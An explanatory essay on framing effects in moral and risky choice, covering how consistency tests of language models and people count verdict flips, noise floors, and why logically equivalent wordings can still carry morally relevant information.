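# Framing and morally relevant context in consistency tests of moral judgement

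## What does a consistency test take for granted?

A consistency test of moral judgement presents one moral case in two wordings and compares the answers. If the answer changes, the tester counts this as a fault, reasoning that the facts did not change and a good judge would have given the same answer both times. Psychologists have given people such pairs of wordings for more than forty years, and they call each possible description of an option, event or case a *frame*. Artificial intelligence researchers now run the same kind of test on language models. In both fields, the score is meaningful only if the two wordings present the same case, and the tester decides whether they do before anyone answers.

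Suppose a narrator writes: "My flatmate asked me to wake him at seven for a job interview. It was raining, I had slept badly, and I forgot. He missed the interview and shouted at me, and I told him to buy an alarm clock. Was I in the wrong?" A tester makes three separate edits to this story. The weather edit replaces the rain with sunshine. The third-person edit retells the events in a neutral voice, so that "the main person" forgets to wake "the flatmate". The history edit adds one line: "This isn't the first time I've done something like this."

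Few people would expect the sunshine to alter the verdict, though that depends on the story. Had the quarrel been about the narrator's refusal to drive the flatmate across town, rain would have made the refusal worse. The history edit looks like new evidence. A narrator who knows that he forgets such things had reason to set an alarm of his own, or to say no. (The line may also count a little against the flatmate, if he knew it too.)

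Rewriting a first-person account in the third person is the hard case. The events stay the same, but the first version comes from an interested party who chose what to include and what to leave out, while the retelling reads like a report from someone with no stake in the matter. A reader therefore has more reason to allow for self-serving omissions in the first version. The tester has to decide whether a good judge should take this difference into account, because the two texts don't contain the answer.

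All three edits come from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. A separate language model wrote the edited versions and was told not to change relationships, intentions or outcomes in the weather edit. The researchers expected weather edits and third-person edits to leave the verdict alone. They accepted that the verdict might reasonably change when an edit added evidence, such as the narrator's admission of a pattern. They also concede that a change of narrator can subtly alter how much agency or intent a reader sees, and that this can matter morally.

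Their own quality check gives an idea of how far "same case" is a matter of judgement. Two reviewers read 100 edited posts, and both found that every one preserved the core conflict. Asked whether the edit had also introduced unintended changes, one reviewer said yes for 19 posts and the other for 8. They disagreed about 25 posts, which means they both flagged only one. Each still passed at least 95 posts overall.

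### Running the test on a language model

The researcher first writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva include the post in their prompt and ask the model to choose one of five labels, then explain its choice in a paragraph. The labels are that the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the post leaves out too much to tell.

This forced verdict makes the answers countable, but it can also suppress replies that would otherwise give no verdict. When the researchers sent the unedited posts without any instructions, 21% of the replies contained no verdict, against 2% or less under two of the prompts that required a label. The 21% is probably too high, because a second model sorted the free replies into the five labels, and in a check against human readers it found "no verdict" more than twice as often as they did. Forced labels also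 complicate the third-person edit. The original prompt offers the forum's own slang labels, but the third-person prompt has to offer others, such as one for "the main person", so the new labels may be what causes a change in verdict.

A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A single answer is therefore a sample of what the model might have said. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva set the temperature to 0.4, which is fairly low, and gave each unedited post to four models, three times each. They took the most common answer as the reference verdict. They then ran each edited version once and counted a flip whenever its verdict differed from the reference.

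The *flip rate* is the share of prompt pairs on which the verdict changes. With $y_i$ for the answer to case $i$ before the edit, $y_i'$ for the answer after it, and $N$ cases:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{y_i \neq y_i'\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if an answer changes and zero otherwise. If a tester alters the weather in 100 dilemmas and 9 verdicts change, the flip rate is 9%. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) applies the formula separately to edits of each strength, so that a heavy rewrite is not compared with a changed adjective.

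Some of those nine flips might have happened even if the tester had sent the identical text again, so they don't yet show that the weather affected the verdicts. The rate at which a model's verdict changes on an identical prompt is its *noise floor*, and there is more than one way to calculate it. Suppose the model judges the same 100 dilemmas three times before any edit, and its verdicts all agree in 90 cases and split two to one in the other 10. The simplest floor is the share of cases without full agreement, here 10%, and by that standard nine flips are within the noise. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculate it this way. GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts on 96.1% of posts, for a floor of 3.9%, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%, for a floor of 13.4%.

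A flip compares two verdicts, though, and this floor compares three, which gives chance more opportunities. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) contains a formula that puts the comparison back on a footing of two. If $V$ answers to one item include $n_c$ answers for verdict $c$, the chance that two of them, drawn at random, agree is

$$P = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{V(V-1)}$$

For a two-to-one split, this gives an agreement rate of (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2), or one third, so two draws disagree two thirds of the time. Ten such cases in a hundred produce a floor of 6.7%, which the nine flips now exceed.

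The floor that fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's design is still lower, because they compare one new answer with the majority of three, and a majority is steadier than a single answer. If a model wavers between two verdicts on a case and gives one of them 80% of the time, there is a 48% chance that three runs do not all agree, a 32% chance that two runs disagree, and a 26% chance that a new run departs from an earlier majority of three. For any model that wavers between only two verdicts, the last of these figures is between one third and two thirds of the first. The published floors of roughly 4% to 13% therefore probably overstate, by at least half, the flips that repetition alone would produce in this design. Some small flip rates that look like noise when compared with those floors may be real effects.

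Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely next word, does not reliably remove the problem, though in principle it should. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a trial in which a model compared two answers to each of 50 questions and repeated every comparison ten times at temperature zero. The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the questions, and the average flip rate across all 50 was 6.4%. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether models called software tools correctly, and found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of items changed at least once across re-runs. A tester therefore has to measure the noise floor for the model and task at hand rather than rely on a figure from another study.

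Even a well-measured noise floor may be too low a threshold. In the same audit, rewording the prompts while keeping the request intact moved the scores far more than re-running them did. An edit to a moral case might therefore exceed the noise floor simply because it changed the wording. For this reason, *Compared to What?* (2026), which deals with medical cases, compares a targeted edit with both repeated answers to the unchanged prompt and answers to a plain paraphrase. Some effects that exceeded the variation between repeated answers were indistinguishable from the effects of paraphrasing.

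### Three ways of being the same

None of this arithmetic tests the assumption that the two versions should be judged alike. Two sentences can be "the same" in at least three senses, and a pair may be the same in one sense but not in another.

Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* when each is true exactly if the other is. For example, if 85% of patients survive at least five years after a treatment, then 15% die within five years. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that giving different answers to two such descriptions is irrational only if they are also *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which description the speaker used. The survival and death descriptions are not information equivalent. As McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) explain in *When and why framing effects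 are neither errors nor mistakes*, a speaker's decision to talk of survival is some evidence that the treatment saves more people than the usual one, which a patient choosing a treatment would want to know. Similarly, on the account that Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe, calling minced beef "75% lean" hints that beef is usually less lean, and calling it "25% fat" hints that it is usually less fatty.

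Two versions of a case are *morally equivalent* when they do not differ in any stated or reasonably inferred fact that bears on the verdict. "Half of Tom's debt to his sister is paid" and "Half of Tom's debt to his sister is unpaid" are logically equivalent, since neither can be true without the other. But "unpaid" suggests that the money is due and that Tom is late with it, which bears on whether he has wronged her. The pair is therefore not morally equivalent for a reader who has to judge whether Tom behaved badly.

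Whether two descriptions are morally equivalent depends on the question as well as the wording. If somebody asks whether the doctor lied about the treatment, the answer is no in either case, because the survival and mortality figures are equally true. The hint about other treatments, which matters to the patient's choice, does not change that answer.

Two versions of a case can be morally equivalent without being logically equivalent. The flatmate story set in rain contradicts the same story set in sunshine, but the weather makes no moral difference. The third-person retelling is close to logically equivalent to the original, since the same events must have happened for either version to be true, and the dispute is over what a reader may infer from the change of voice. The history edit adds a fact that plausibly bears on blame. If a tester counts a changed verdict as a fault, the two versions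 must be morally equivalent. Unlike logical equivalence, moral equivalence can't be checked without a view about what matters in the case.

### The disease problem

The best-known pair of wordings in this field comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes for fighting it, treating the estimated consequences as exact. One group read the options in terms of lives saved, another in terms of deaths.

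| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 people) | 200 people will be saved. Chosen by 72% | One-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds chance that nobody does. Chosen by 28% |
| "Die" (155 people) | 400 people will die. Chosen by 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Chosen by 78% |

With 600 people at risk, the sure option saves 200 and leaves 400 to die, so describing the options by lives saved or by deaths doesn't change the numbers. The gamble, a one-third chance of saving all 600, also saves 200 on average. Most people chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

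Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted himself. The evidence is a gap of 50 percentage points between two groups. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other wording. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, add that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes, though they give no figures.

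McKenzie and colleagues report figures from a recent experiment in which each participant read both versions of a slightly modified problem. Among the 53% who answered a comprehension question correctly, 71% chose the sure option under the "saved" wording and 55% under the "die" wording. About a fifth switched, which is in effect a flip rate for people. The shift was in the usual direction, but it was 16 points instead of 50, and a majority chose the sure option under both wordings. To attribute all the switching to wording, we would also need to know how many people change their answer when they read the same version twice.

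Tversky and Kahneman interpreted their result as a violation of *description invariance*, the rule that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same choice. In a later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they call the rule so basic that theories of choice tend to assume it without stating it. They called the two versions of the disease problem equivalent on the grounds that the versions differ only in whether they count lives saved or lives lost.

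## Why should equivalent descriptions get the same answer?

Whether the switch in the disease problem counts as a fault depends on the reasons for accepting description invariance. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman treated invariance as an elementary consistency requirement for rational choice, and in 1986 they argued for it more fully.

The argument starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Under this theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. The theory rests on four main assumptions, which Tversky and Kahneman ranked by how hard they are to give up. The easiest to give up is cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which both options lead to the same result. Next is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to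 C should prefer A to C. Dominance is harder to give up, since it requires only that people choose an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the others. Invariance is the hardest. Tversky and Kahneman noted that many theorists had already dropped cancellation and some had dropped transitivity, but said that everyone accepted invariance.

The economist Kenneth Arrow called the same rule extensionality. The word comes from logic, where a sentence is extensional if replacing one name for a thing with another name for the same thing doesn't change whether the sentence is true. "The Morning Star is a planet" stays true when "the Evening Star" takes its place, because both names refer to Venus. Applied to choice, the idea is that people's preferences are for the option itself, so any accurate description of it will do. Mathematical models of choice build this in by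 representing an option as a list of outcomes with probabilities. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" both become 200 alive and 400 dead, for certain. Because these models don't record the wording, they can't predict that it will matter.

Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion follows in four steps:

1. A theory of rational choice is adequate only if it requires the same preference under equivalent descriptions of a problem.
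2. People's preferences change systematically between equivalent descriptions.
3. A theory that describes people accurately must therefore allow for such changes.
4. So no theory of choice can be both "normatively adequate and descriptively accurate".

When people were found to violate cancellation, theorists weakened the theory of rational choice to fit their behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman held that invariance could not be dropped in the same way, because a theory that let the wording decide would no longer be a theory of rational choice. Their prospect theory, which they offered as a description of how people choose and not a defence of how they choose, does let wording matter. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, and each extra unit counts for less the further it lies from that point. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good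 as saving 600, which favours the sure option. Four hundred deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.

They also had evidence for the second step beyond the disease problem. In one experiment people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 surgery patients 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years, while for radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same statistics as deaths. Radiation was favoured by 18% of those given survival figures and by more than twice that share of those given deaths, because its advantage was then presented as removing a 10% risk of dying at once. The effect was as large among experienced physicians and business students with statistical training as among clinic patients, so ignorance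 of arithmetic can't explain it.

All of this assumes that the paired descriptions are information equivalent as well as logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie object in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that researchers have generally taken information equivalence for granted.

This objection applies less to one demonstration in the 1986 paper. The researchers asked 150 people to make two choices together. In one, 84% took a sure gain of \$240 over a 25% chance of \$1,000. In the other, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing \$1,000 over a sure loss of \$750. The 73% who did both chose a combination that gives a 25% chance of winning \$240 and a 75% chance of losing \$760. The two options they rejected together give a 25% chance of winning \$250 and a 75% chance of losing \$750. That pair is \$10 better either way, but 3% chose it. When the researchers showed people the combined odds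 and amounts instead, everyone picked the better pair.

McKenzie and colleagues reject description invariance as a general rule, but they accept that this combination of choices is an error. Dominance, unlike invariance, doesn't assume that a person can rank every pair of options or that a frame conveys no information. They doubt, though, that people often face such finely calibrated pairs outside the laboratory. Each choice in the example is defensible by itself, so the harm comes from combining them.

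### Like cases

Someone who prefers surgery under one description and radiation under another mostly puts himself at risk, but moral verdicts affect other people. Suppose a magistrate fines one driver and lets off another who did exactly the same thing, because one report is worded "did not stop at the light" and the other "drove through the light". The fined driver can complain that the magistrate failed to treat like cases alike, and that complaint doesn't depend on expected utility theory.

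The complaint rests on supervenience, the claim that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Few philosophers deny it. So if two texts describe the same act, a judge who condemns it after reading one and permits it after reading the other has made at least one mistake. A tester can establish this without knowing which verdict is correct, which is very useful in ethics because competent people disagree about many cases.

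Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, applies the reasoning to wording. Anyone who judges an act wrong is committed to judging it wrong when a narrator describes it in a Scottish accent, because the accent has no bearing on whether the act is wrong. She thinks the same holds for the choice between "kill" and "save". A person who would condemn the act under one wording and approve it under the other therefore forms moral beliefs in a self-contradictory way, even if they read only one version.

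Supervenience concerns acts, though, and a judge usually has only a text describing the act. Two texts about the same act can give different evidence about it, and different verdicts may then both be reasonable. The moral argument therefore supports equal verdicts only for versions that are morally equivalent.

### How far wording moves moral verdicts

Early evidence came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that people were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the question was worded in terms of saving the five than when it was worded in terms of killing the one. In both cases, people knew that if the lever was pulled, five would live and one would die.

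*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that each described a moral scenario in positive terms, such as lives saved, and in negative terms, such as lives lost. Where separate groups read the two versions, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, so the groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation. But journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, and small studies with weak effects were conspicuously scarce. When the researchers filled in 93 presumed missing results, the estimate fell to 0.22. If answers are normally distributed, the average person who reads one wording falls at about the 69th percentile of people who read the other when the effect is 0.50, and at about the 59th when it is 0.22.

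Most of this evidence comes from a single story, the disease problem, which asks people which programme they favour. In one comparison, 207 of 243 effects came from this problem or an adaptation of it. McDonald and colleagues count a medical decision on someone else's behalf as a moral judgement. Demaree-Cotton leaves out both the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments, arguing that choosing what to do differs from judging whether it is right. McDonald and colleagues also required only that the two versions have the same expected value. They acknowledge the objection that such versions may still convey different information, and reply that one would have to settle this case by case.

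Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher and one of McDonald's co-authors, had already used these effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, his first premise is that a belief lacks this kind of justification if it was formed in circumstances that make it unreliable and the believer ought to know this. Framing effects make intuitions unreliable, because they produce conflicting verdicts that can't all be true. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances, and people ought to know that too. So in those circumstances a moral intuition needs support from further reasoning. This conclusion is narrower than scepticism, because people can still be justified in verdicts they can argue for.

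Demaree-Cotton replies that a process can be open to framing effects and still be reliable, because its reliability depends on how likely a given verdict is to depend on the frame. She estimates that likelihood from the difference between groups shown different frames. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, participants read about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. Of the participants who read the stranger version first, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. She infers a 22% chance that the order determined any one participant's answer. Across the significant effects she collected, the average was about 20%, which leaves about 80% of verdicts unchanged. This is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested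 is enough to defeat justification.

McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their minds, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If 88% of one group and 66% of the other hold a view, 22% of people could be switching, but so could 46%, with 34% abandoning the view and 12% adopting it. So her figures, taken at face value, allow at most 80% stability. For a better estimate, researchers have to give both versions to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

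Two considerations favour Demaree-Cotton. Studies with striking results are easier to publish, so the gaps in her table are probably too large. And a verdict that depends on the frame is wrong under only one of the two frames. If people meet both equally often, a 20% chance of dependence adds only a 10% chance of error. (The verdicts that never move may of course be wrong under both.)

Her sample is a poor guide to how wording affects judgement, however, because nearly all the effects in it come from changing the order in which people read several cases. Only four come from a change of wording, and all four replace a named character with "you". She argues that this replacement may be morally relevant, because readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about a stranger's. The third-person edit raised the same difficulty for van Nuenen and Sachdeva.

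The evidence shows that wording changes some moral answers, probably by a modest amount on average. McDonald and colleagues point out that the acceptable amount of change depends on the stakes. For example, an error rate that is harmless in a questionnaire may be intolerable when a jury decides a case.

### Do people want to obey the rule?

Critics kept disputing whether the two versions of the disease problem are really equivalent, and Kahneman and Tversky eventually left that judgement to the people making the choices. In a 2000 passage quoted by McKenzie and colleagues, Kahneman explained that the chooser carefully considers both versions and decides whether their differences justify different choices. If she decides that they don't, but has chosen differently, she is inconsistent by her own standard, and nobody else has to rule on what is "truly equivalent". Kahneman called this a "lenient"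 form of invariance. The 1986 paper had come close to it by applying invariance to descriptions that the chooser would, on reflection, see as the same problem.

The lenient rule suits preferences better than moral verdicts. A patient has final authority over which features of a treatment matter to her, but a magistrate has no such authority over which features of a defendant matter. If he concludes on reflection that a foreign accent justifies a heavier fine, he satisfies the lenient rule but still fails to treat like cases alike.

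Even for preferences, breaking the rule is a mistake only if people want to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky claimed in 1984 that they do. They reported that respondents who saw their conflicting answers were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, respondents still wanted the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, but also wanted their answers to be consistent. Kahneman repeated in his 2002 Nobel biography that people who show framing effects wish their minds could avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues note that these were anecdotes, with no count of how many people felt this way.

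In 1993, Deborah Frisch asked participants whether the two versions of the disease problem should be treated the same. Among those who had switched their answer between versions, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that they should. So roughly a third to a half of the people who switched did not think they had made a mistake.

McKenzie and colleagues went further and gave people the arguments, following Slovic and Tversky's 1974 suggestion that if a principle is rational, people who understand it better should accept it more. In their first experiment, a doctor can tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Participants saw the results in a pie chart, which made the equivalence plain. Some read an argument that the wording should not influence the patient, some read an argument that the doctor's choice of words reveals an attitude,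 some read both, and some read neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to let the wording influence her, and the arguments made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, participants rated minced beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed the descriptions side by side and explained that only the framing differed. About 15% of participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. Participants also scored how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had done so averaged 6.4 and the others 3.3. After everyone had read arguments on both sides, the average across all participants rose from 4.7 to 5.4, away from invariance. But participants were comparing the beef with other beef on the market, and the wording may hint at how it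 compares. Someone could therefore think it reasonable to respond to that hint and still accept invariance when the wording gives no hint.

The third experiment used the modified disease problem. Here the argument against invariance was that a hard problem allows several legitimate perspectives and that different wordings may bring out different ones, with no mention of hints. Participants rated switching at 0.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, slightly on the reasonable side. The rating was 1.3 among those who had switched and 0.1 among those who had not. Neither argument changed these views much.

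These results undercut the claim that people generally want to obey invariance, but they are weak evidence that the rule is wrong. People who have just given two different answers have a motive to call that reasonable, so the switchers' higher ratings may reflect a wish to defend their own answers. The third experiment's figures also cover only the participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the results may depend on how they phrased the arguments.

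Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found people much more willing to follow rules. They offered participants six rules for choosing between money lotteries, including transitivity and dominance, and let them have the rules choose for them. Someone who adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A rather than C. About 85% wanted the rules to choose for them. Only about 10% accepted deliberately perverse versions, such as one that would have given them C, so participants weren't simply agreeing to whatever the researchers proposed. Yet those who adopted a rule broke it in their own choices about as often as those who hadn't. When shown the conflict, people revised their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and renounced the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they left the conflict unresolved.

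This fits Kahneman and Tversky's account of people breaking rules they accept. But description invariance was not among the six rules, and people choosing between lotteries have no speaker's wording to interpret. The participants were also choosing for themselves rather than judging anyone's conduct.

Part of the result has also failed to hold up. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment on one of the rules with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more demanding rules. That explanation seems a poor fit for the consistency rule, which requires only that someone who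 picks one lottery over another should pick it again the next time. Consistency is the closest of the six to description invariance, and Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people regard breaking it as a mistake.

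## What does a speaker's choice of words tell a listener?

When speakers have reasons for choosing one of several logically equivalent frames, a listener can learn relevant facts or attitudes from the choice. Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*. For example, the label "85% lean" can hint at how the beef compares with other beef, but only because butchers don't choose their words at random. If they tossed a coin between "85% lean" and "15% fat", a shopper could learn nothing from which phrase they used.

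A listener may learn something from a doctor's choice to say that 85% survive when she could have said that 15% die. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, accept that if A and B are logically equivalent, a person who knows A can't draw any conclusion that a person who knows B can't also draw. But they deny that this argument covers framing experiments. In practice, a participant knows A only because somebody said "A", and "the doctor said that 85% survive" is not logically equivalent to "the doctor said that 15% die".

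### How speakers choose a frame

McKenzie and Nelson (2003) studied how people describe a four-ounce cup with water up to the two-ounce line. If the cup had been empty beforehand, 88% of people called it half full. If it had been full, only 31% did, and the rest called it half empty. (These percentages come from a blog post, Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), whose writer added them to a quotation from the paper's abstract.) The speakers seem to have used the cup's earlier state as their reference point and named whichever had increased, the water or the empty space.

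"Full" and "empty" have pleasant and unpleasant overtones, which may also affect the choice. Sher and McKenzie (2006) avoided this problem by using colours. Each participant rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, so they would expect black to come up about five times. Others had a die with one black side and five white, so they would expect black about once. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, which made surprising results common. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of those with the mostly white die reported how often black had come up, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. The two groups saw the same result and differed only in what they had reason to expect.

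### The condition in probabilities

Suppose a speaker chooses between two logically equivalent frames, A and B, and *C* is a background fact that the listener would like to know. The choice leaks information about *C* if speakers are more likely to say A when *C* is true than when it is false:

$$P(\text{says A}\mid C) > P(\text{says A}\mid \text{not } C)$$

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect on the listener:

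$$\frac{P(C\mid \text{says A})}{P(\text{not } C\mid \text{says A})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(\text{says A}\mid C)}{P(\text{says A}\mid \text{not } C)}$$

The fraction on the left is the listener's odds that *C* is true after she hears A. It equals her earlier odds multiplied by the last fraction, which is above one whenever the condition holds. Anyone who doesn't say A says B, so the matching fraction for B is below one. Her probability for *C* should therefore rise if she hears A and fall if she hears B.

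The rates from the dice experiment show how large the shift can be. Imagine that a friend rolls a die out of sight and reports that black came up three times in six. The listener knows that the die is either mostly white or mostly black and thinks the two equally likely. Three of each colour is as probable with one die as with the other, so the result itself doesn't help her. But her friend chose to mention black, which 83% of people do with a mostly white die and 36% with a mostly black one. The probability that the die is mostly white is now

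$$\frac{0.83 \times 0.5}{0.83 \times 0.5 + 0.36 \times 0.5} \approx 0.70$$

If the friend had said that white came up three times in six, the rates would have been 17% and 64%, and the probability would have been about 0.21. A listener who treats the two reports as interchangeable ignores a difference of 49 percentage points in that probability.

The formula also shows when a frame conveys nothing about *C*. If the listener already knows whether *C* is true, multiplying her odds by any ratio leaves her certain. If speakers say A equally often whether or not *C* is true, the ratio is one and her odds don't change.

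### Do listeners notice?

McKenzie and Nelson also put people in the listener's position. Participants read that somebody had described a glass as "half full" or "half empty" after the amount of water had changed, and judged whether it had been full or empty before. As predicted, people who read "half empty" were more likely to think that it had been full. People were also more likely to infer that fewer patients had survived under an old medical treatment when the new one was described as having a 50% survival rate rather than a 50% mortality rate.

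Listeners seemed to respond to how informative each phrase is. Speakers generally prefer to describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is more informative than "half full". If a listener starts out thinking the cup was equally likely to have been full or empty, the cup percentages above imply an 85% chance that a "half empty" cup used to be full, but only a 74% chance that a "half full" cup used to be empty. McKenzie and colleagues report that people also drew stronger inferences from "half empty".

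People who answer a questionnaire about wording may guess what the researcher is after. Sher and McKenzie (2006) therefore gave participants two clear cups, one full of water and one empty, and asked them, "just to get things started", to pour water from one to the other and put one cup on a marked spot. They asked some participants for "a half-full cup" and others for "a half-empty cup". Both cups held the same amount after the pouring, so either met the request, but participants were more likely to choose the cup that had started out full when asked for a half-empty one. In another version, participants had to provide a cup containing a quarter of the water. They could pour a quarter across and choose the newly filled cup, or pour three quarters across and choose the original one. They chose the original cup more often when asked for a cup that was "3/4 empty" than when asked for one that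 was "1/4 full". A follow-up questionnaire showed that participants did not know what the experiment was about.

### From the inference to the framing effect

These experiments show that listeners draw conclusions from frames, but not that those conclusions cause framing effects. A shopper may infer that "25% fat" beef is fattier than most and still dislike it mainly because "fat" is an unappealing word. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested the causal link in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017) by dividing the process between different people.

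Their 414 participants, students at the University of California, San Diego, imagined recruiting for a college basketball team and looking at the file of a player with a "quite unusual" record. One group read that he "made 40% of his shots" or that he "missed 60%", and rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. A second group read the same descriptions and instead estimated how a typical high-school player performs. Each member of a third group received one of these estimates as background information, then rated the player from a description that gave both figures, made 40% and missed 60%.

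| Group | "Made" | "Missed" |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the player after reading one frame | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimated the share of shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% |
| Rated the player using another person's estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 |

In the bottom row, "made" and "missed" refer to the frame that the estimator had read. The third group saw no one-sided description of the player, but they rated him higher if the estimate they were given came from someone who had read "made". The inference about typical players was enough to produce a framing effect.

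However, it may not account for the whole effect. The gap between ratings was 0.81 standard deviations for people who read a single frame and 0.40 for people who received an estimate. Leong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these two effects, but with groups of this size the test could easily have missed one. The difference between the estimates was barely significant (*p* = 0.046), and it fell short of significance (*p* = 0.065) when the researchers put back eight people they had excluded for giving the player's own 40% as typical. The third group also received the estimates as facts, whereas people may give less weight to their own guesses about typical players.

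If a frame works by helping people guess what is normal, it should matter less to people who already know. Leong and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. They recruited 364 people online, a little over half of them through an advertisement for fans of the NBA, the American professional basketball league. Participants rated a player who "made 60% of his free throws" or "missed 40%". Anyone who follows the league would know this is poor, since only 6 of 122 players that season fell below 60%. Participants then took a six-question quiz on the NBA, with ten seconds per question to stop them looking up the answers.

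The researchers estimated that a person who got every basketball question wrong would rate the player 2.27 points higher in the "made" version, while a person who got them all right would rate the player 0.56 points higher. The same people also rated a medical treatment described in terms of survival or death. The gap there was about 2.4 points regardless of how much they knew about basketball, so fans were not simply immune to framing. The smaller gap among fans in the basketball ratings is hard to reconcile with the theory that frames work through pleasant and unpleasant associations, because "made" should sound as good to a fan as to anyone else.

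An unplanned analysis weakens the result, because only the women showed the predicted pattern. The men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge. Leong and colleagues reply that their account predicts the effect will shrink only in a group that shows it to begin with. That is fair, but it means the evidence comes from fewer than half of the participants.

McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2000) had already found a similar pattern in a different task. Participants imagined that they were studying a link between genes and personality, and that everyone had genotype A or B and personality X or Y. Some tested the hypothesis "if a person has personality Y, then they have genotype B". Others tested the logically equivalent hypothesis "if a person has genotype A, then they have personality X". All participants then learned about one person with A and X and another with B and Y. Most said that the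 person whose traits the hypothesis mentioned gave it stronger support.

This makes sense if people tend to frame hypotheses in terms of rare events, which other research suggests they do. Suppose someone wonders whether dwarfism causes extra fingers. A person with dwarfism and eleven fingers would be strong evidence, because the combination would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Another tall person with ten fingers would be almost no evidence. So a listener who doesn't know which traits are rare can reasonably guess that they are the ones in the hypothesis. When the researchers used real conditions and reminded participants which were rare, the effect of wording virtually disappeared.

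Expertise doesn't always prevent framing effects, though, since physicians choosing between surgery and radiation also showed them. Leong and colleagues argue that knowledge protects people only if it supplies the particular fact that the frame hints at, and that hypothetical medical cases give doctors little chance to apply what they know. This explanation is less convincing for lung cancer than for a made-up disease, because we might expect a physician to know roughly how dangerous the operation is.

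### Attitudes and recommendations

A speaker's choice of words can leak what she thinks of the thing she is describing, as well as facts about what is normal or what came before. In an experiment by Duchon, Dunegan and Barton (1989), participants playing the supervisors of a research team gave it a larger budget after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 of the 50 had failed.

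Sher and McKenzie (2006) reversed this experiment to see when people choose to talk about a team's successes. Half of their participants read about a superb team, whose members led their fields, took on very difficult projects and were admired by other researchers. The other half read about a very poor team. Both teams had the same success rate, and since the superb team attempted harder projects, it wasn't clear what rate to expect from either. Participants then completed sentences describing the team to a supervisor, and in one of them they had to mention either its successes or its failures. They were much more likely to mention successes if the team was superb. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason, beyond the success rate itself, to think well of the team and give it more money.

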